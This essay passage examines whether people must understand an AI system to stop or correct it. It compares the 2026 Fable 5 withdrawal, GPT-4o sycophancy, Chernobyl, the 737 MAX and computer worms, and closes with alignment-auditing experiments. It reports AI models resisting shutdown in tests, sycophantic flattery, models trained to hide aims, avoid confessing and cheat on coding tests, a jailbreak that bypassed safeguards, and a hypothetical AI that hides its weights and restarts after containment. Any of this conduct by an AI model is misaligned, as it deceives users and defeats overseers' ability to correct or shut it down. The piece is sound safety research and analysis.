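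Conitzer explores a stranger kind of automatic stop, in which developers give an AI system the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. They would put the system inside a deliberately weak software enclosure, with an off switch just outside. If the system had an ability that would worry people, that ability should also let it break out and switch itself off. This might remove the need for anyone to notice the danger in time, but the developers would have to predict which abilities are dangerous, and Conitzer acknowledges that they could get this wrong.

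### "Just unplug it"

A common reply to premise 2 is that anyone can switch off a computer without understanding what it is doing. The best evidence for this view is that the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department order that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. *Anthropic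 disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order arrived.

Officials relied on legal power here and didn't need to know how Anthropic had trained the model or what it computed internally. Some design knowledge did play a part. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, which alarmed the government, and Anthropic's staff had to know how to switch the models off. But the argument is about scarce knowledge, whereas skilled users can learn how a model behaves and any company should know how to withdraw its own product.

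Conditions were also unusually favourable for a quick shutdown. Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed the order at once, and its customers could still use its other models. A company that fought such an order in court might have taken longer to comply, and it would have had grounds to challenge this one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order as arbitrary because it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog described export-control rules as a strained legal basis for the order.

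The order may not have achieved much, either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model the company tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the government acted before anyone had made a diagnosis and withdrew a widely used product while the ability it was worried about remained available elsewhere.

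*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), a philosophy paper, defends a more cautious version of the objection. The usual argument that AI systems will resist shutdown is that a system can't achieve its goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could conflict with keeping itself running. If its actions were about to cause a global catastrophe, that catastrophe would also set back many of its goals. In recent tests, some leading models resisted shutdown in artificial situations, although clearer instructions reduced or removed the behaviour.

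Thorstad concludes only that existing arguments haven't shown shutdown to be hard in the cases that could end in catastrophe, not that it is easy. He is discussing systems that resist shutdown, but unplugging can also fail when the system doesn't resist.

### When unplugging is not enough

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a system off is often a practical and effective safeguard. It works if people identify the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and can interrupt them without creating a greater hazard. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary ways, but their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often.

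**Copies in many places.** A large AI service runs many copies of a model at once, sometimes in data centres that belong to different companies or lie in different countries. Stopping one copy ends the activity only if the others depend on it. This becomes a problem when nobody controls all the copies. Dispersal alone need not prevent a shutdown. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in an evening, although customers also reached it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

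This is the normal situation with an open-weight model. If the Commerce Department had sent its letter to the developer of one, the developer could have taken down the download page, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working. The authorities would have had to find each machine or persuade its owner to switch it off. A corrected version would help only where owners chose to install it.

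Nobody has a list of where the copies of an open-weight model are, and people could not locate them by knowing how the model works inside. Open-weight models are therefore a good answer to "just unplug it" but only weak support for premise 2.

If people don't know where a dangerous system is running, they may have to switch off far more than that system. Gruetzemacher classifies responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. At the mildest level, a developer handles the problem alone, shutting down a data centre if necessary. The next level is shutting down whole regions of a cloud service or parts of the internet. (Shutting down the whole global network would be particularly difficult, according to an earlier RAND analysis that Gruetzemacher cites.) The last resort is to cut off electricity and other critical infrastructure, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for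 billions of people.

Better knowledge of where a system runs would let people choose a narrower shutdown. Participants in RAND's exercises asked how to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down all of them, and thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad.

Even a wide shutdown might stop an AI system only temporarily. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the authorities relax their measures. The framework therefore distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it, because lifting containment too early would let the system start up again. The scenario is speculative, but ordinary malware can also survive a restart.

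**Services that people depend on.** In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its AI from military use, after a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that the military had six months to phase out Claude because it was already widely embedded in military systems. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

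Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times (2026) reported that recertifying systems could take months, and that some users were delaying the switch while others prepared to return to Claude as soon as the dispute ended.

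The dispute was about contract terms, so the users had little reason to hurry and might have moved faster if Claude had been malfunctioning. Still, the organisation planned to keep using the system for months, even though it had every right to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who can still do the work themselves, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. To prepare these, someone has to know what depends on the system.

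The effects of an AI system's actions can continue after it is switched off. Herrmann describes a warehouse in which one AI component decides to reorder goods and a second AI system chooses the supplier and arranges the transport. If the manager switches off the first component after it has placed a mistaken order, the lorry still arrives. To prevent that, the manager needs to know which other system received the order and how to cancel it there. Similarly, switching off an agent that has already sent payments or installed faulty software on other computers prevents further damage, but someone still has to trace what it did, which requires knowing how the agent was connected to everything else.

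### Correction and the GPT-4o update

People can stop an AI system without diagnosing the problem if someone is willing to accept the consequences. Correcting the system usually requires a diagnosis, and how much the people involved have to understand depends on the kind of correction.

The fix that ended the Fable 5 affair required fairly little understanding of the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous, to target the technique that Amazon's researchers had described. Anthropic's engineers therefore knew what to look for and didn't have to explain why the model responded to the technique as it did. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

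The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the return of Fable 5 the next day. The models had gone offline within hours but took more than two weeks to come back. The company was meanwhile reviewing the evidence and negotiating with the government, so the delay doesn't measure how long the repair took.

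A case from OpenAI shows more clearly that acting on a problem and diagnosing it can take different amounts of time. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

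According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

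They did all this before they knew what had caused the problem. OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned that staff were still testing fixes. By 2 May OpenAI had a more detailed explanation, but it called this an "early assessment" and was still working to understand the problem fully. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' stored memories also seemed to make the sycophancy worse in some cases.

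Restoring an old version of ChatGPT counts as a correction, because it removed the sycophantic update while people kept using the product. So even a correction doesn't always require a diagnosis. But this one worked only because OpenAI had an earlier version that behaved better. The company also lost whatever was good about the update, and it couldn't safely try again until it knew which changes to leave out. Working that out required knowledge of the training recipe, which OpenAI's staff had and outsiders did not.

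Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They couldn't say what was causing the odd behaviour. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

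## What past accidents and computer worms show

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update because it still had a version that behaved better. The operators of reactor 4 at Chernobyl had a button that sent the control rods into the reactor to end the chain reaction, which looked like an even simpler remedy. On 26 April 1986 one of them pressed it, and the reactor exploded about seven seconds later. If premise 2 ever applies to stopping a machine as well as repairing one, it should apply to this accident.

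### Chernobyl

The fullest account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's advisers revised their 1986 report. For the first report, they had relied on Soviet experts, who blamed the operators and did not mention the flaws in the control rods. The 1992 report reprints the findings of a later Soviet commission, which put much more of the blame on the designers.

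In a reactor, a uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing (positive) or dying down (negative). Control rods absorb neutrons, so lowering them into the core normally reduces reactivity.

At Chernobyl, most control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. The graphite kept water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, out of the rod's channel while the rod was raised. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below. As the rod came down, the absorber entered at the top and slowed the reaction there, but the graphite pushed water out of the bottom, and the reaction there sped up. Engineers call this a positive scram, a scram being an emergency shutdown.

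The effect would have mattered little if enough rods had already been partly inserted. The core was also so large that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors, so slowing the reaction in one did not necessarily slow it in the other. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. When cooling water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water had, so a rise in power made more steam, which could raise the power further.

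That night the staff were shutting the reactor down for maintenance, and while doing so they wanted to test whether a turbine slowing to a halt could briefly power the pumps. At 00:28 the reactor's power unexpectedly fell to about 30 megawatts, far below the 700 planned for the test. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators had to withdraw more control rods to raise the power to 200 megawatts. They were required to shut down if the rods left in the core added up to fewer than 15. Experts later calculated that the number had fallen to 8.

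The operators broke a rule, and in 1992 the IAEA's advisers still thought some of their actions were badly misjudged. But the operators didn't know what the rule was for. They thought it was meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and nobody had told them that the shutdown button might not work if they broke it. They also couldn't easily check whether they were following it, because a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number.

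The test began at 01:23:04, and the operator pressed the button 36 seconds later. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, had drawn up the test programme and was in the room. In a 1991 article for Nuclear Engineering International, he recalled that it was quiet, nobody seemed concerned and no warning signal was showing. By his account, they were simply switching the reactor off because the work was done. The first alarms came three seconds after the operator pressed the button. Calculations cited by the Soviet commission suggest that the power then increased by a factor of several tens in about five seconds.

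The commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive, but that nobody could be certain what had set off the surge, and that the falling flow of cooling water may have contributed. The disagreement hardly matters for premise 2, because on either view the operators did not know that their stop control could speed up the reaction instead of stopping it.

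The operators had even seen signs of the problem. Dyatlov wrote that after earlier emergency shutdowns, they had sometimes noticed signals of a sudden rise in power and dismissed them as false alarms because they couldn't explain them.

Knowing about the graphite at 01:23 would probably not have saved the reactor. The commission believed that from about 00:30 nobody could have used the emergency system without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. The staff needed that knowledge about an hour earlier, before they pulled out so many rods.

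Engineers had already found the effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's reactor 4. The reactor's scientific managers warned that it was dangerous and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The design organisation then told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The limit was never added to the operating procedures, and nobody explained the matter to the staff. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

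An experienced operator could have understood the explanation in a few minutes. The argument depends on this kind of knowledge, which few people have but which is easy to pass on. The case also gives some support to premise 4, because the few people who understood the flaw had nearly two and a half years to correct it.

### Fix the machine or explain it?

Dyatlov thought that explaining the reactor to its operators was the wrong remedy. In a second article for Nuclear Engineering International, in 1995, he mocked the IAEA's advisers for objecting that the staff had not learned enough about the reactor's dangers. The advisers were discussing cooling water close to its boiling point, another condition that they thought could lead to a surge. He replied that if a reactor can explode in conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is "to prohibit operation. What need is there for explanation?"

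Dyatlov took the same view of the rods. Operators will always make mistakes, he argued, so designers must ensure that a mistake cannot have such consequences. He had a personal interest in this position because he had spent almost four years in prison and believed that the designers had escaped nearly all the blame. But people without his grievance agreed. The Soviet commission quotes representatives of the reactor's scientific managers, who admitted that the safety of a nuclear plant "cannot be based on instructions". They wanted a reactor to shut itself down whenever a reading passed its limit, without waiting for the operator.

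The designers' response also supports him. Less than a month and a half after the accident, they announced their main changes, including extra absorbers in the core, rods that stayed at least 1.2 metres inside it, and a minimum of 30 rods instead of 15. Later they added an emergency system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. They also redesigned the rods to remove the water below the graphite, so operators no longer needed to know about the graphite to press the button safely.

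This is a good objection to the idea that operators must always understand what they operate. But somebody has to understand a flaw to fix it, and the speed of the repairs suggests the designers had known roughly what to do all along. Chernobyl lacked people outside the design organisation who understood the problem and could insist on a repair. The IAEA's advisers thought a proper independent review would surely have revealed the defects.

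Dyatlov remarked sarcastically in 1991 that if the designers had revealed how the reactor behaved, operators "would have been rather difficult to find". But if he was right, telling operators about the flaw would have forced the designers either to fix the reactor or to run it without staff.

The objection also holds only if somebody can produce the safe design. Soviet engineers could do so once they had to, but the developers of a trained network cannot yet specify exactly what a safe one would be. People will therefore have to keep watching the network and sometimes intervene.

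In a passage the IAEA report reprints, Edward Frederick, an operator during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, argues that engineers should analyse every situation before an operator has to face it, and should watch how an operator reacts as part of that analysis. Boeing watched how its pilots reacted but failed to act on what it found.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

New, larger engines made the 737 MAX less stable than earlier 737s in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots disabled it.

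*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what people at Boeing knew about this. The report followed an 18-month investigation and is openly hostile to the company, but it is based largely on Boeing's own emails and documents.

In November 2012 a Boeing engineer described simulator tests in which MCAS activated when it should not have. One company pilot, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". In aviation rules, that word means a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough.

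Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Six internal documents repeated the finding about slow reactions between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. In 2015 another engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could cause trouble. The following year, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his own corrections, participants in a meeting decided that this needed only a small adjustment and that a faulty sensor reading did not call for a redesign. The chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, told the committee that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second reaction time. Even inside Boeing, knowledge of the design was scattered, and the people who raised the right questions did not have the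 authority to settle them.

Airline pilots knew even less about MCAS. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a change that let it act at lower speeds. A few hours later the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing delete mentions of MCAS from the crew manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flying. The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot had heard about the change by then.

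On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

Unlike the Chernobyl operators, the 737 pilots had an off switch that worked, though in both cases the designer seems to have withheld knowledge that the operators needed. MCAS acted through an electric motor that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. Two cutout switches disconnected the motor, regardless of what had started it. Pilots already had a procedure for using them when the stabiliser moved on its own, and Boeing reasoned that a pilot who knew this procedure did not need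 to know about MCAS.

### The flight before and the disclosure after

The day before the first crash, the Lion Air aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down and the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, saw what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. They regained control, trimmed the aircraft by hand for most of the flight and landed safely.

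The crew stopped the fault with a general procedure, without knowing that MCAS existed. This makes the flight the most difficult case for premise 2. They did have help from a third pilot, who had no special knowledge of the software but wasn't busy trying to fly the aircraft. This supports having more people present, though not necessarily people who understand more.

The crew's success did not help the next crew, because the captain's entry in the maintenance log left out the moving stabiliser and the switches that had saved the flight. He reported only the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, examines this omission alongside how Boeing and the FAA had certified MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the missing information could have helped the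 pilots of flight 610 recognise the problem. One more line in the log might have been enough for this, even without an explanation of MCAS.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash, and that Boeing started the chain of events but other failures were needed to complete it.

By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had ordered them to add the cutout procedure for a faulty sensor to their manuals, though the order did not name MCAS. If the first crew died because nobody had told them about the software, the second crew should have had a better chance.

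According to the preliminary report that Ethiopian investigators published in April 2019, the pilots did use the cutout switches. But the aircraft was flying very fast by then, and they tried to move the stabiliser by hand but could not. They seem to have reconnected the motor to move the stabiliser with it. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and they did not recover.

Investigators still disagree about how much the pilots contributed. According to a summary by the flight-tracking company Flightradar24, Ethiopia's final report named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. The US accident investigation board, the NTSB (2022), took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopians had left them out, and its French counterpart also published separate comments. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in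 design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater part.

If the Ethiopian report is right, the obvious remedy was to repair the aircraft, as Dyatlov would have said, but if its critics are right, the pilots also needed practice. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s but had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. Pilots can learn from a bulletin that a system exists, but not what the controls feel like when it fails or how soon they have to act.

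Another reason the general procedure was not enough is that the pilots knew it as the response to one recognisable fault, in which the stabiliser keeps moving. A failed sensor also set off warnings about a stall, airspeed and altitude, so the crew had to work out which problem to deal with first. Boeing had never tested pilots in a simulator with all these warnings at once. US investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on either of the fatal flights or on the one that landed safely. Delay was also dangerous. In a simulator, investigators found the control column too heavy to move after only two activations that nobody countered.

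Three flights are too few to measure how much difference knowing about MCAS would have made. It might have helped a crew choose the right checklist sooner and so meet the timing condition. But one crew survived without knowing about MCAS, and another crashed even though its airline had received the information. The lasting remedy was the one Dyatlov recommended for the reactor. Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing and the authorities made changes.

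### Outsiders who took worms apart

At Chernobyl and on the 737 MAX, the operators depended on the designers to tell them about the flaw. Outsiders can sometimes work out a design themselves, even when its author doesn't want them to. The best examples are computer worms, programs that copy themselves between computers over a network.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first computer worms on 2 November 1988. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though both figures are rough guesses. The worm kept infecting computers that already had it, until so many copies were running that the machines could do little else. It did not delete files.

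Restarting a computer removed the worm, but another infected machine could soon pass it back. Many administrators disconnected their computers from the network. This protected each computer, but it also cut the administrators off from the people sending out advice, and it didn't fix the security holes that had let the worm in.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and other universities captured copies of the worm and began turning its machine instructions back into readable code. They found that it got in through a debugging feature in a mail program, through a flaw in a program that reported who was logged on, and by guessing passwords. The Berkeley team sent out a first repair within hours, and repairs for the main holes were available by the following evening. It helped that Berkeley's programmers had written much of the operating system the worm attacked, so they only had to learn how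 the worm itself worked.

Morris, who wrote the worm, understood it from the start. In the early hours of 3 November, a friend at Harvard posted an anonymous message on his behalf, with an apology and correct instructions for blocking the worm. The network was so disrupted that hardly anyone saw the message until the university teams had worked out how to stop the worm themselves. Defenders could learn how to stop it from its author or from outsiders' analysis, and in this case the analysis happened to be faster.

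The Morris worm supports premise 2 more clearly than either accident does. People could protect single machines without understanding the worm, but they couldn't safely reconnect them until somebody found out how it spread. The worm also supports premise 5, since several teams in different organisations worked on it at once and exchanged results.

The WannaCry worm spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, ran a copy on an isolated test machine. He saw that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered it for about ten dollars.

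This stopped most of the outbreak, because each new copy of WannaCry first checked whether the address responded and shut itself down if it did. The author may have meant the check to detect researchers, whose test machines often respond as if every address exists.

Hutchins did not know what the address was for when he registered it, although people often tell this story as a triumph of understanding. To count infected machines, he routinely registered addresses that malicious programs tried to contact. He and other researchers confirmed only later that day that he had stopped the worm. Like the Lion Air crew, he used a general method to stop a system before anyone had diagnosed it. He needed a copy of the worm, some skill and the freedom to try things without asking permission.

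The result was also limited, because files the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted and computers that could not reach the address got no protection from it. The lasting defence was a Windows update that fixed the flaw WannaCry used to spread. Microsoft had released it two months before the attack, so the necessary knowledge was already public, but many organisations had not installed the update.

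Anyone whose computer was infected with either worm had the complete program, and a skilled team could read the important parts in hours or days. Among AI models, only open-weight ones give the public that kind of access.

### Selection, hindsight and planning

These cases are famous because something unusual happened in them. Accident investigators write about a shutdown that destroys a reactor, but they have no reason to write about the many times someone stopped a machine without understanding it. Dyatlov wrote that operators at Chernobyl used the same button for ordinary shutdowns and emergencies. Even there, not knowing about the graphite had usually done no visible harm. The accident shows that a stop control can fail in a way its users could not have foreseen, but not how often this happens.

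Selection bias also makes the people who fought worms look more successful than they were. Researchers also worked out how Conficker, a worm that first appeared in 2008, chose the addresses it would contact for instructions. An international group then registered or blocked those addresses in large numbers. This largely prevented the author from using the worm, but it stayed on a great many computers for years because their owners never removed it. Premise 2 is only that understanding is necessary, so Conficker does not refute it, but the case does show that much can remain undone after people have understood a program.

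After an accident, it is easy to see which fact the operators should have known, but beforehand that fact was one among thousands. The Chernobyl computer collected data from about 4,000 points, and at low power an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. If a designer had passed on every known peculiarity of the reactor, the operators could have missed the warning about the control rods. To share a design usefully, someone who already understands it well therefore has to pick out what matters.

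None of these systems could plan. The rods fell the same way whether or not anyone knew about the graphite, and MCAS repeated its command because a sensor kept giving it the same wrong reading. An AI system that plans might change what it does once it learns how people intend to stop it. People might then need to understand it better, because they could no longer rely on its past behavior. But their understanding might also go out of date sooner.

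The nearest thing to this in the cases came from people. Within days of Hutchins's discovery, new versions of WannaCry appeared, some looking for a different address and at least one without the check. Other attackers flooded his address with traffic, apparently to knock it offline and restart the original worm. Hutchins and his colleagues had to defend the address while other researchers analyzed the new versions.

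## What experiments show about knowing how a system works

The people who understood the reactor or the 737 MAX also had different jobs, powers and deadlines from the people who did not, so the accidents cannot show how much difference understanding alone would have made. In an experiment, researchers can teach only one of two groups how a machine works, then give both the same fault to deal with. Psychologists did this with operators in the 1980s. AI researchers now do something similar by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors, who may be people or AI agents, to find it.

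### Learning a control panel

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) trained 40 paid volunteers to make a light flash on a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. Everyone learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned them by rote. The other half first studied a diagram of the system supposedly behind the panel, a weapon from the television series *Star Trek*. In the diagram, power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and the knob selected which accumulator fed the weapon. This group had to pass a quiz on the system before learning the procedures.

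The group with the explanation took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, and the rote group took 270. In three tests, the last a week later, the group with the explanation got 80 percent of trials right and the rote group got 67 percent. The experimenters had deliberately put pointless steps in some procedures. After a week, the group with the explanation skipped these steps in 48 percent of the trials where that was possible, compared with 16 percent for the rote group.

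When the device worked normally, both groups could nearly always operate it a week later. The explanation helped much more when the secondary accumulator failed, a fault that no light on the panel indicated. Everyone who had been given the explanation then switched correctly to the main accumulator, but only 63 percent of the rote group did.

The explanation also had drawbacks. It took 19 minutes to learn but saved only about 13 minutes of training. People who had studied the diagram also more often concluded, mistakenly, that the device could not work, and so never pressed the button. This mistake made up 28 percent of their errors, compared with 5 percent of the rote group's. In an emergency, an operator who wrongly reasons that a control is useless could be worse off than one who simply tries it.

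In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair gave ten new volunteers no procedures and asked them to work out the steps while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram needed an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, using a method that takes at least 7. Four of the other five needed an average of 26 actions for a method that takes 5. When the malfunctions began, the group that had studied the diagram took about 9 actions to deal with each one, and the other group took about 23.

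By their last round, the rote group had become just as efficient. Each group had only five people, but the result makes sense. People can learn to run a device by trial and error if mistakes have no serious consequences and they have enough attempts, but the operators at Chernobyl could not learn what the shutdown button did that way.

### Theory and procedures in a simulated plant

A harder test used PLANT, a computer simulation in which an operator routes fluid through tanks connected by valves and tries to produce as much as possible. In *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, Morris and Rouse (1985) gave every participant minimal instructions. One group got nothing more, a second also got procedures, a third got principles describing how the process behaves, and a fourth got both procedures and principles. The participants then had to keep production going while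 diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures.

A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but the instructions had no effect on how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures did keep the plant steadier. In *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, Morris (1983) recommended writing good procedures, being sparing with theory, and helping operators use the knowledge they already have.

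This is some evidence against premise 2, because understanding should help especially when a failure is unfamiliar. But in a later experiment on a simulated process, people trained in how the system worked controlled it better than people trained in procedures, especially when the faults were unfamiliar and complex. The people trained in procedures did better on lower-priority tasks, and noise disturbed them less.

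The results are probably mixed because only some kinds of theory help an operator work out what to do. Kieras concluded in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that knowledge of a device helps when people can infer the exact steps from it, and that general principles and the device's overall purpose are not important. Someone who knows that the knob chooses between two accumulators knows what to try when one fails, while someone who knows only how fluid behaves in a network of tanks still has to work out which valve to close.

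By this standard, a reactor physics course that didn't cover the graphite might not have helped the Chernobyl operators. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for specific facts about a system than for general theory.

### Auditors looking for a planted aim

To test whether an audit works, researchers need a model whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

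In 2025 a group led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and had human teams look for it. The aim was to please reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, rather than to be useful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. One technique involved was the sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into recognisable concepts.

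Four teams are too few to show which tools helped them succeed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. AI agents can start again with no memory of the last attempt. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could question the model, search its training data and inspect its internals found the secret aim in 13 percent of attempts. Interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding it.

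Few outsiders get either kind of access to a closed model, so this is some of the best evidence that scarce knowledge of a system's design helps people find a fault. But the evidence comes from a single planted aim. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, which may have inflated the results. The agents sometimes failed in ways that a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation.

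### What access to the internals adds

Tests on many models have been less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. In each attempt, an AI agent investigated one model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent had a different extra tool in each set of attempts.

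With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the internals. The most effective one raised the success rate to 58 percent. No tool that examined or altered the internals did as well overall. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but they lowered it by almost four points on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

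In one case, access to the models' internals helped an agent discover how they behaved, but it may not be necessary. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But with two of the tools that only wrote prompts, it succeeded in 15.

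Part of the problem was that the agent used good evidence poorly. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to concepts from programming competitions, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Naur's outside programmers had similar difficulty with documentation. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools.

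Whether a model's internals are worth examining also depends on how truthfully the model explains its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed its own hidden rule, based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and then predicted others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

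| What the investigator had | Model trained without explanations | Model with true explanations | Model with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each fact influences the model's answer. It helped most when the investigator had little other evidence, improving accuracy by about ten points when there were only three decisions to study and no true explanation. Most of the other tools that read the model's internals did not reliably improve accuracy. They could often show which facts the model represented, but not which ones it used to decide. For rules that used four facts, every method scored between 57 and 61 percent, not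 far above guessing.

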